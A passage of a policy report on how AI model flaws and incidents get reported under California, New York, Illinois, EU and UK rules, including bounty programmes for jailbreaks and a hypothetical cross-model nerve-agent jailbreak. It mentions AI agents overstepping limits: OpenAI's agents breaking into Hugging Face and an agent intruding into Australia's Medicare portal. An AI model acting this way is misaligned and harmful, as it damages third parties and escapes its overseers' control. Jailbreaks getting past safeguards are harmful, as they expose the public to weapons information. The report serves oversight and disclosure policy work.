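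No count of the reports received since January was public by early September, and the first annual totals are not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She also said that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. If no reports have been received, it might be because nothing reportable has happened, companies are not reporting, or the definition is too narrow, and aggregate figures will not show which.

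Several people and organizations now want a broader law. Wiener argues that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed that bill, has since asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report on carrying out SB 53, calls for California to ensure that it gets enough information on serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors also worked on the working group's report, so it comes from supporters of the law's basic approach.

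The law's own update process will not widen the definition of a critical safety incident. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to three other definitions, all of which concern which models and companies the law covers. It has been collecting comments through a form on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Widening the incident definition would take a new bill, and even a bill that covered accidents during testing would leave out flaw A unless it also covered serious weaknesses that haven't yet hurt anyone.

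### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The state later amended it, and the final version takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the act provides no working reporting channel before then.

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* describes the act, written by Assemblyman Alex Bores, as building on SB 53, and Ziosi says the California law inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But the California working group had already described bills in both states in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The final New York text may well have borrowed from California's, but New York's effort began separately.

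The working group described those early bills as requiring published safety protocols and yearly third-party audits. New York seems to have dropped the audit requirement before its bill became law, because KTVU reports that Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, was the first law in the nation to require third-party safety auditors. California dropped its audit requirement before SB 53 passed.

An audit could show that a company ignores the reports it receives, but it does not give someone who finds a flaw anywhere to report it. The working group distinguished contractors, who test a model for its developer, from independent outsiders. If developers choose and pay their auditors under the Illinois law, those auditors will be closer to contractors.

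## Outside researchers and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

If a patient died after following a chatbot's dosage advice, the European Union's AI Act would require the developer to tell the AI Office, part of the European Commission, provided the model was advanced enough to come under the Act's strictest rules. California's incident law would not require a report. The EU also has unusually firm written protection for outside testers. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice, published in July 2025, that bars them from suing independent evaluators or closing evaluators' accounts because of their tests. But each company selects its own evaluators, and a researcher whom no company has selected can count on little more than an address for security reports.

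### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models on the EU market. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure the models against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

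The AI Act itself requires companies to report incidents. Experts drafted the rules on outside evaluators for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, deriving them from the Act's general duty to assess and reduce risks and from Recital 114 in its preamble. A company that doesn't sign the Code must therefore still report incidents, but it can argue that it assesses its risks well enough without outside evaluators.

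The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a provider that signs and follows it can show that it complies with the Act with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other methods. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and only the third chapter, Safety and Security, deals with Article 55.

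### How the rules on outside testing changed

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One was Rishi Bommasani, who was also lead author on the California working group's report, but his group for the Code covered transparency and copyright, not outside testing. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text came out on July 10, 2025.

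The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included a safe harbour commitment. Providers of closed models would have given external assessors secure access to released models and let them publish their findings under a responsible disclosure framework. The chairs suggested checking this with indicators such as access within 30 days of a formal request, freedom to publish 60 days after notifying the company, and a bug bounty with guarantees against retaliation. Providers would also have included external assessors' reports in the Model Report, the document on a model's risks that each provider sends to the AI Office.

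The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept most of this and added detail. Providers would have run a research program with free credits, including access to versions of a model without some of its safeguards, and contributed to a "legal and technical safe harbour regime". Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had proposed a safe harbor with the same two parts, legal and technical, in 2024. The similarity makes it likely, though not certain, that their proposal influenced the draft.

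The final text, which the Future of Life Institute hosts online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*, does not contain the phrase "safe harbour". Most of the substance survived in Measure 3.5, though other provisions changed more. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing.

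| Subject | In the drafts | In the final chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Duty, with exceptions | Duty, with exceptions |
| Access and protection for selected evaluators after release | Duty | Duty, with exceptions for access |
| Security channel for outsiders | Example in the third draft | Duty, unless the company achieves the same aim another way |
| Bug bounty for model flaws | Encouraged, then an example | Example |
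| General reporting channel | Example in the third draft | Example |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Commitment of its own | Example of a healthy risk culture |
| Sending outsiders' post-release reports to the AI Office | Duty | Gone |
| Numerical targets, such as access within 30 days | Suggested in the second draft | Gone |

A signatory has to consider an example but may decide against it. The security channel provision became firmer between March and July, which favoured the researchers. For someone who finds a flaw in a released model, the most important loss is the duty to pass outsiders' reports to the AI Office.

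### Why the drafters made these changes

The main dispute about outside testing concerned evaluation before release. Companies told the chairs that there were too few established evaluators, that the requirement could be unnecessary and onerous, and that it could become a system of official approval before launch. Others wanted strict, mandatory testing. In response, the chairs made the Model Report due at release rather than earlier, and let companies disagree with evaluators if they recorded the disagreement. They also proposed a grace period until November 2025 in the third draft. Under the final text, a company that searches early for a qualified evaluator and finds none can go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

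Testing after release was much less controversial. The chairs wrote that few respondents had objected to it in the first draft, so they used the second draft to spell out what a safe harbour might involve. Early opposition to protecting researchers does not seem to be what later weakened the provisions on outside reports.

The chairs dropped several numerical targets because companies could game them. For example, a company could give one friendly laboratory access within 30 days and discourage everyone else from applying. Some respondents had also read the targets as compulsory, which the chairs had not intended.

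In the European Commission's third draft, the chairs explained that signatories should "pick and choose" methods for monitoring models after release that suit their capabilities, their business model and the risk. That reasoning makes sense for logging, because a company that publishes its model's weights can't see how people use them. It is a weaker reason for making reporting channels optional, since any company can run an inbox.

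The last round of changes came with much less explanation. In a statement published with the final chapter, the responsible chairs referred to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not connect either to a particular measure, so it is unclear why the Model Report no longer includes outsiders' post-release reports.

Some civil society groups supported the Code on broader grounds. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines. Governments regulate the engine's safety and do not separately certify each car model that uses it. The comparison fits flaw B, the chatbot's dangerous medical advice, because a dozen health apps built on one model could all give the same bad answer. It also suggests that complaints from those apps' users should reach the company that made the model.

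### Whom the protection covers

The promise against retaliation is wider than most company safe harbors. It covers technical measures as well as lawsuits, so a company that closed an evaluator's account because of her tests would break it. Anthropic's policy of February 2025 dealt only with legal action. The promise also applies to tests of a model's behaviour, not just security research.

Evaluators have to meet five conditions. Four are prohibitions:

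- They must not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission.
- They must not intentionally access or misuse users' confidential data in breach of EU law.
- They must not intentionally use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety.
- They must not threaten anyone with their findings.

Outside evaluators must also follow the company's public procedure for responsible disclosure, under which the company may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. Thirty business days is about six weeks, close to the 45 days that CERT/CC usually allows software vendors and much shorter than the 90 days in both the 2024 safe harbor proposal and OpenAI's bounty rules. If OpenAI applied its bounty rules to its evaluators, it would exceed the Code's limit, though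 it could have a separate procedure for them.

The exception for longer delays covers findings whose publication would materially increase the systemic risk. A working jailbreak for biological weapons information would surely qualify, so the Code might not stop a company from keeping one secret for years. Secrecy of that length was the main complaint about the confidentiality agreements in the biological bounties.

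A bigger limitation is that the promise, on its natural reading, protects only evaluators the company has selected. It covers "the independent external evaluators", in a passage about people to whom the company has given access after judging their applications against published criteria, and one condition refers to "their access". A graduate student who tests chatbots at home would therefore have no protection until a company selected her, even though she meets the definition of "independent external" in the chapter's glossary, which is having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company.

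A researcher could argue for a broader reading of the Code, because signatories agree to interpret it in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and her work serves that purpose. A company's lawyers would probably disagree, so a cautious researcher should assume the narrower reading. The Code therefore protects good-faith researchers only in a weakened form.

### One report, step by step

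Suppose the person who found flaw A, the jailbreak that works on several companies' models, used it to get instructions for making a nerve agent from three signatories' chatbots. She used ordinary accounts, and none of the companies has selected her as an evaluator.

An outside researcher first needs somewhere to send a report. Measure 3.5 obliges signatories to monitor their models after release and to take into account a list of example methods. The list includes user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties, but also watching public forums and known malware for patterns of use. A company could comply by watching only forums and malware, without opening a channel for reports about its model's behaviour.

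If a researcher finds an address, no measure obliges the company to answer her or sets a deadline for a reply. The company's duties depend on the risk her report reveals. Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory's safeguards must also hold up against jailbreaking, so it can't treat a nerve-agent jailbreak as out of scope, though many bounty programs do. If the report gives the signatory reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, it must update its Model Report within a reasonable time. If it concludes that the risk is no longer acceptable, it must act, for instance by strengthening safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

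The company itself decides whether one jailbreak has "materially undermined" its case. If it had assumed in its Model Report that people would find some jailbreaks, and that its filters and monitoring would catch their use, it could conclude that nothing important had changed. xAI has signed this chapter, but the chapter would not have entitled Rich Barton-Cooper to more than the automated reply he says he received to his jailbreak report. A signatory would still have to consider such evidence when it assessed the risk.

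The AI Office learns of the jailbreak only if the company updates its Model Report, and then receives the new version within five business days after the company confirms it. For its most capable models, a company must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies. In both cases the AI Office gets the company's account of the risk, which need not include the finder's report or mention her. The second draft would have given the AI Office outside assessors' reports even when the company had a low opinion of them.

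The first company has no duty to warn the other two. Under the chapter, a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" is a ground for companies to update their own Model Reports, which gives them a reason to pay attention to each other's problems. But nobody has used flaw A in an attack, so there has been no incident and probably no near miss. The AI Office could pass the information on, and signatories would then have to take it into account when they identify risks. This is a weaker form of routing because it depends on the AI Office knowing about the flaw and choosing to share it.

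The outcome would be worse if flaw A produced only convincing fraud emails. Fraud is not one of the four risks, so the company would first have to decide whether the problem was systemic. Flaw B has a similar difficulty. The chapter lists a tendency to "hallucinate" as a possible source of systemic risk, and public health as one of the things at stake. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker chatbots also give bad medical advice, so a company could reasonably leave flaw B out of its systemic risk assessment.

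### When a flaw hurts someone

Flaw B fits the rules on serious incidents much better. Article 3(49) of the Act covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law on fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One seriously injured patient is enough, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

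The Code adds deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, counted from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model contributed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

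A company must report an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model played a part. The first report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement and any response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report includes a root cause analysis, which covers any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

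If flaw B seriously injured 200 patients over a year, each injury would count, although a company may group similar incidents from the same reporting period. The AI Office could then see a pattern even if nobody had measured the chatbot's error rate. But a company can report only the injuries it knows about. A patient who takes the wrong dose may never mention the chatbot to her doctor, and her doctor may never tell the developer.

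The Code reduces this problem a little. Signatories must review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. A case in the AI Incident Database, which does not send its reports to developers, could therefore still reach a signatory. Signatories must also help users and other third parties report incidents to the company or the authorities, by telling them about direct reporting channels, "if available". This does not oblige a company to create a channel. In the second draft, helping third parties to report was only one of several suggestions.

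Signatories also recognise in the chapter's recitals that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This partly addresses Barton-Cooper and Gleave's suggestion that developers stay silent because a written record could help a plaintiff, but it covers the company's own reports, not its correspondence with researchers.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the definitions matter. California's emergency office said the attack by OpenAI's agents fell short of its reporting threshold. Under the Code, which OpenAI has signed, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and cyberattacks are among the examples. The Act's definition depends on the harm, however, and it is unclear whether the damage to Hugging Face amounted to serious harm to property. Even so, an EU regulator would have a much easier case for demanding a report than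 a California one.

### Does the Code support vulnerability reporting?

HackerOne, the bug bounty platform, commented on the drafts and welcomed the final Code. In *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, Booth and Woolslayer list secure third-party vulnerability reporting and bug bounties among the chapter's requirements and conclude that such practices are "no longer optional for advanced AI systems". HackerOne sells both services, so it has a commercial interest in that reading.

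They are mostly right about ordinary security flaws. Measure 6.2 and Appendix 4.5 require signatories to provide secure channels for third parties to report security issues, or to achieve the same aim in some other way. The same appendix includes competitive bug bounties for a company's public-facing systems, "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks", which leaves a company some room to decide that it doesn't need one.

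The claim does not cover flaws in how a model behaves, because these security rules exist to prevent unauthorised access to a model, its unauthorised release and its theft. An outsider who finds a way into the servers that store a model's weights can use the secure channel. The finder of flaw A has not gained access to anything, so a company could tell her that the channel does not cover her report. Reporting channels and bounties for model behaviour appear only as optional examples in Measure 3.5. Weaker models may not have the security channel either, because the security commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights people can already download.

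The post also goes too far in saying that signatories will be "presumed to conform" with the Act. In the preambles to the second and third drafts, the chairs wrote that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. HackerOne's reading could still do good if it persuades companies to open broader channels than they have to.

### Other ways to reach the authorities

An outside researcher who gets no answer from a company might turn to the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Signatories to the Code must take relevant information from the panel into account when they identify systemic risks, so they could not simply ignore flaw A if a panel member took it up. However, the Code contains no procedure for submitting a finding to the panel, so the researcher would have to persuade a member herself.

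The Code's only complaints procedure is for copyright. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must name a contact point for rights holders and give their complaints fair consideration and a timely response, unless a complaint is clearly groundless or repetitive. A chemist who has found a nerve-agent jailbreak has no similar right to a response. The copyright chapter shows that the drafters could write a simple duty to respond, with an exception for nuisance complaints. A similar duty for model flaws would have helped both the chemist and the patients affected by flaw B.

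Whistleblowing rules protect people who work for the company. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The second draft described the main duties under that directive, such as acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. The third draft would have had companies promise not to retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks, and tell workers each year about an AI Office mailbox, if one existed. The final chapter lists non-retaliation only as one possible sign of a healthy risk culture, though the directive still applies.

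The chairs thought this left a gap, and in their July 2025 statement they asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers, with anonymous communication, response deadlines and clear rules on trade secrets. This would help an employee who knew that her company had ignored reports of flaw A. It would help the finder less, because these protections depend on having learned something through work for the company. An evaluator under contract might qualify, but a researcher with an ordinary account would not.

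This leaves four routes for a researcher without a contract. She can:

- report a security flaw through the company's secure channel
- report a serious incident, if the company or the authorities provide a channel for it
- apply to become an evaluator
- use whatever other inbox the company has chosen to open

Only the evaluator's route comes with a promise against retaliation.

### Who signed, and when enforcement began

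By April 2026, the European Commission listed 28 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that do not build models with systemic risk, so the Safety and Security chapter places no practical burden on them. xAI signed only that chapter and has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

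Neither Meta nor DeepSeek is on the list of signatories. A provider that has not signed must still follow Article 55 if its model on the EU market carries systemic risk, including the duty to report serious incidents, but it has made no promise to independent evaluators. Meta's bounty also excluded most safety problems in 2025, so an outsider who found flaw A in one of its models had weaker protection than a selected evaluator at OpenAI or Google.

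The number of companies with these duties could change quickly. When the chairs wrote the chapter, they assumed it would bind five to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models. Covering more companies would have some advantages for flaw reporting, because less capable systems can be jailbroken too. But it would also bring in small companies that may struggle to support outside evaluators, although the chapter lets them ask the AI Office for help.

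The rules took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. If a signatory had wrongly closed a researcher's account at the end of 2025, it would have broken its promise, but the AI Office would have had no power to punish it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. These powers could help outside researchers indirectly. Signatories must record the key decisions in their risk assessments and show those records to the AI Office on request, so an official who heard that a company had ignored a jailbreak could ask how the company had dealt with it.

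That depends on having enough staff to ask. In July 2025 the chairs called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI. Outside researchers could supply some of that knowledge at little cost if the AI Office had an easy way to receive it.

Providers have until August 2, 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Those include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three that the chairs named as examples of models with systemic risk.

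## National guidance and AI plans outside the United States and the European Union

The United Kingdom left the EU before the AI Act and has no equivalent law, so its government has relied on voluntary guidance. Under a security code from January 2025, AI companies should publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. In September 2025, two British agencies advised developers on programs that take reports of jailbreaks. Both texts give some help with flaw A, the jailbreak that works on several companies' models, but almost none with flaw B, the chatbot's dangerous medical advice, because they were written mostly with attackers in mind.

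### One clause in the British security code

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on January 31, 2025, several weeks before researchers proposed a standard flaw report and a coordination center. The Code's 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. The Code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. When the government asked for views between May and August 2024, 80% of respondents endorsed its plan.

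Clause 6.4 requires developers and "system operators", the organisations that deploy a model within their own infrastructure, to "implement and publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy". The clause sets no further terms, so each company chooses the policy's scope and whether to set a deadline for replying, and need not promise anything to the person who reports.

The British Code's mention of operators is useful because the White House commitments left operators' duties unclear. A firm that follows the Code and runs a symptom checker on another company's model needs its own reporting policy, so that users who find a security flaw can report it to that firm.

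The government describes the Code's subject as AI security, which it treats as a subset of cyber security, but jailbreaks arguably fall within it. The glossary defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with "specially crafted inputs" so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes, which describes a jailbreak well. Clause 2.2 requires companies to design systems that withstand such attacks. But the glossary doesn't define "vulnerability", so a company can publish a policy that excludes jailbreaks and still satisfy clause 6.4, as OpenAI's and Google's 2025 rules probably did. The Code therefore requires companies to design systems that withstand jailbreaks but lets them reject reports of jailbreaks that succeed.

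The clauses that come closest to addressing flaw B concern monitoring. Operators should analyse their logs to check that models "continue to produce desired outputs" and to spot unexpected behaviour. They must also tell users about a system's limitations and likely failures. A log can show that a chatbot recommended 50 milligrams of a drug, but a pharmacist or a patient who fell ill would have to point out that the correct dose was five.

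The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* covers a wider range of problems. It applies each clause to four imaginary organisations: a company with a chatbot app, a fraud detection service, a large language model platform, and a small organisation that releases an open model. For the platform, the recommended threat analysis includes jailbreaking and "overreliance", meaning that people trust a model more than they should. Overreliance is a large part of what makes flaw B dangerous.

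The guide's clause on encouraging employees to raise security risks also gives examples of reporting systems that accept problems of this kind. The chatbot company gives staff a template that covers inappropriate responses. The fraud detection service lets staff report biased results anonymously and tells them what it did about their concerns. The platform keeps a central register where employees log unexpected outputs. Only the open-model team also takes reports from outsiders, by letting external contributors to the project file risks as tickets. An employee of the chatbot company who noticed flaw B would therefore have a form for reporting it, and the form would work equally well for a patient if the company put it on its website.

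### How far the Code passes a flaw on

An earlier wording of the Code would have done more to spread news of a flaw. HackerOne's *Cyber Security of AI*, an entry in the bounty platform's list of regulations, describes the Code as still to come and evidently quotes a draft. In that draft, developers who could not provide an update were to have ways of "escalating issues to the wider community, particularly customers and other Developers". In the final text, they need only "mechanisms and contingency plans to mitigate security risks".

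The phrase dropped from the draft would have suited jailbreaks, because the draft clause described flaws that cannot be fully fixed, and developers often say this of a model's susceptibility to jailbreaks. "Other Developers" might have meant only firms adapting the same model, but a researcher could reasonably have read it to include competitors. The draft was weaker on disclosure, calling for a process that would support an open culture "within the organisation", whereas the published clause requires a policy that people can find and understand.

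The final Code still requires some information to pass down the supply chain. Under clause 3.2, a developer that cannot resolve a security threat has to tell the operators that use its system, and they have to tell their users. If a developer applied this to flaw A, a bank that had built a customer service assistant on the model would learn that the safeguards were unreliable and could limit what the assistant does. A rival developer whose model had the same weakness would not be told unless it was also a customer. The clause also recommends "detailed descriptions of the risks", which a developer would have to write carefully because some of the users who receive them will want to try the jailbreak.

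| Element | Code of Practice, January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Standard report | Absent |
| Scope beyond security | Absent, though jailbreaks arguably count as security attacks |
| Open channel | Adopted for vulnerabilities: a published, accessible policy |
| Protection for good-faith researchers | Absent |
| Routing | Diluted: developers tell operators about threats they cannot resolve |

The Code asks for less than the British government asked of leading developers around the 2023 Bletchley summit, when it also wanted reports of bias and a legal safe harbour for security research. This is partly because the Bletchley requests went to a handful of wealthy companies, while the Code is for any business that builds or deploys AI, and a ten-person firm could not easily run a channel for every kind of complaint. That is a good reason for a modest minimum, but it does not explain why the Code has no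 safe harbour, which a small firm could offer at very little cost.

### From a British code to a European standard

The government always intended to turn the Code into an international standard through ETSI, a standards body based in France. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted a full European Standard on December 8. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) repeats the sentence on disclosure policies word for word and keeps the rule that developers warn operators about threats they cannot resolve. It has the same security scope as the Code and includes no safe harbour or report form.

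The standard was weeks old at the end of 2025. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards.

The ETSI standard uses the same wording but may carry more weight, because ETSI has a companion document on how to assess whether a system conforms. A hospital choosing a chatbot supplier could ask for such an assessment, which it could not do with a pledge. The assessor would check that a policy exists and that people can find and follow it. The provision does not cover what happens after a report arrives, so a company that answered each jailbreak report with only an automated message could pass.

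The ETSI standard builds on the British Code and on the AI security guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA issued in November 2023, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Those guidelines are the main link between this British work and Asian governments. Claire W (2023), introducing them for the NCSC, lists two Japanese government bodies, South Korea's National Intelligence Service and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore among the supporting agencies, along with counterparts in Israel, Nigeria and Norway. The governments of Japan and Canada had also backed the G7 code of conduct that autumn.

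An endorsement of this kind shows that officials agree on principles, but it does not give a researcher in Tokyo or Singapore anywhere to report a jailbreak. Each government has to decide separately whether to provide a reporting channel. Japanese officials took a more practical step in July 2026 by helping write CISA's guide to disclosure programs, though the guide covers only security.

### The advice on bypassed safeguards

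The most specific British guidance on flaw reporting is *From bugs to bypasses*, a blog post published on September 2, 2025. It is by Kate S, technical director for security of AI research at the National Cyber Security Centre, and Robert Kirk, a research scientist at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Its stated purpose is to explore how far cyber security methods can reduce the risks of generative AI. The "bypasses" in the title are safeguard bypasses, which are roughly what most people call jailbreaks.

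The two agencies began with the methods in the NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, a general guide for organisations of any size, which describes encouraging reports as being in their own interest. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they also drew on AISI's experience of testing safeguards and helping to judge the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a contest in attacking AI agents. They discuss Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes and, judging by their names, only the bounty programmes pay for reports.

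Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the agencies broadly welcomed the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic. They expected such programs to keep safeguards effective after a model's release, encourage responsible disclosure and give researchers a way to practise their skills. They also cautioned that sorting and managing the reports could cost a company a great deal, and that having a program does not by itself make a model safer.

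They say a developer needs mature security and disclosure processes before it opens a program, because otherwise it may mishandle the bypasses that people report. It should also review its safeguards internally first and address the weaknesses it finds. This makes sense for a bounty, since a company shouldn't pay outsiders for jailbreaks its own staff could easily find. It is less convincing as a condition for accepting any reports, because Flaw A exists whether or not the developer is ready to hear about it, and an inbox that somebody answers needs little preparation. A cautious company could cite the advice as a reason to postpone setting one up.

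The agencies recommend defining the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success, but they leave its breadth to the developer. OpenAI's contest to find one prompt that would get a model to answer ten biological questions fit this recommendation very well. A program for medical errors could fit it too, for example by asking for a set of ordinary questions on which the model gives a dangerous answer more than 1% of the time. But the agencies wrote about bypassing safeguards, and flaw B doesn't involve bypassing any.

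They also want reports that staff can easily track and reproduce, and suggest unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing. This would help with the poor reproducibility that troubled Google's staff. An identifier for the exact conversation would let the company confirm that the model gave the answer, though it would still need repeated tests to learn how often the model does so.

Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University, responded that disclosure alone is not enough and that defences have to keep pace with attackers (reported by Rowe). The agencies had said much the same. His point is a better argument for acting quickly on reports than for doubting their value, because a developer has more trouble defending against a technique it has never seen.

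### Six questions the agencies left open

Kate S and Kirk encouraged more research on six questions, including the level of payment and how open a program should be, but did not give their own answers to those two. Companies and coordinators have since acted on most of the six, usually for one kind of jailbreak at a time.

| Question in September 2025 | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|
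| Which other tools can developers borrow from cyber security? | Bug bounty platforms and CERT/CC's case system handled some jailbreak reports |
| What incentives do participants need? | Top rewards for biological jailbreaks reached $35,000 at Anthropic and $50,000 at OpenAI |
| How should developers deal with a bypass once they know of it? | Anthropic trained a filter against the one reported in Fable 5, which also blocked more harmless requests |
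| How can organisations cooperate on attacks that work across models? | CERT/CC and the Frontier Model Forum passed on some reports voluntarily |
| How severe is a bypass if nobody knows where the model is in use? | Anthropic and partners drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks |
| How public should a program be? | Anthropic opened its cyber program to anyone; the biological programs remained selective |

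The question about attacks that work across models is the most important one for flaw A. CERT/CC had handled two such jailbreaks more than four months before the post, which provided a working, if uneven, example. The British agencies recognised the problem and asked for research into it. Since the NCSC already advises companies on disclosure and AISI already tests their models, they could have tried forwarding a few reports themselves, and would probably have learned more from that than from further study.

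The severity of a flaw is hard to rate because it depends on how the model is used. If a flaw gets a model to ignore its operator's instructions, the result may be a rude character in a video game but a serious breach in an assistant with access to medical records. The developer that sells access to the model often can't see what its customers have built. If it assumes the worst use, it will rate nearly every jailbreak critical, but if it considers only the model, most will seem minor. Anthropic's scale mostly avoids this problem by comparing a jailbreak with attackers' existing tools. That works for hacking, where people know roughly what those tools can do, but it would work badly for the medical records assistant, where the harm depends on what the assistant is connected to.

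The agencies' caution about openness left developers free to continue their existing practices. A company could cite official support for bounties while admitting only vetted applicants and requiring secrecy from them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. If so, and if new jailbreaks keep appearing, a company's safeguards depend on a steady supply of reports, and it would gain more from an open program than from an annual contest.

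### Plans for incident reporting in October 2026

On October 12, 2026, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect organisations from AI-powered threats and "loss-of-control" risks (AI systems acting outside human control). According to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), he said the changes would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses" and ensure that serious incidents get a proper review. The NCSC and AISI would also work with a government department on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. Officials had yet to settle many of the details.

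If the amendments pass, the government will start to collect reports of things that have gone wrong, but the plans that Muncaster describes do not include a channel that outside researchers can use. An operator of an essential service might have to report that an AI agent had disrupted its systems. The finder of flaw A has no incident to report, but her finding might count as a near miss. That term usually means an event that almost caused harm. Her finding would qualify if the definition also included a demonstrated way past the safeguards on weapons information. Flaw B could come within the bill if a hospital's AI system gave the wrong doses and the government counted that as a risk to an essential service. The bill would probably not cover a patient who asked a chatbot at home.

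Carla Baker, who works on UK policy at the security company Palo Alto Networks, said that a mandatory regime would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier" AI and how the law defined an incident. California's handling of the Hugging Face attack supports her point about the definition of an incident. She also argued that reporting has to come with close monitoring of what AI agents do, citing an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, which took months to detect and disclose. Her company sells security monitoring, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but a company does have to notice an incident before it can report it.

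Monitoring and outside reports can both help detect AI incidents. If a law had required reports of the Hugging Face attack only from the organisation responsible for the AI system, officials would have had to wait until OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. A channel that also accepted reports from victims and researchers would have let officials act sooner, and it would be easy to add before the details are settled.

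The rest of the announcement concerned work by the government's own specialists. AISI has resumed testing advanced models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing such models. This testing is valuable, but it depends on the permission of a foreign government and of the developers, whereas anyone with an ordinary account can look for flaw A once a model is on sale.

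Ministers also plan to use advanced AI to find weaknesses in government systems. Earlier internal hackathons found more than 400 software flaws in public sector systems, and Narayan said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Like Gold Eagle in the US, this effort covers software flaws, so it would not detect a jailbreak or a pattern of bad medical advice from an AI model.
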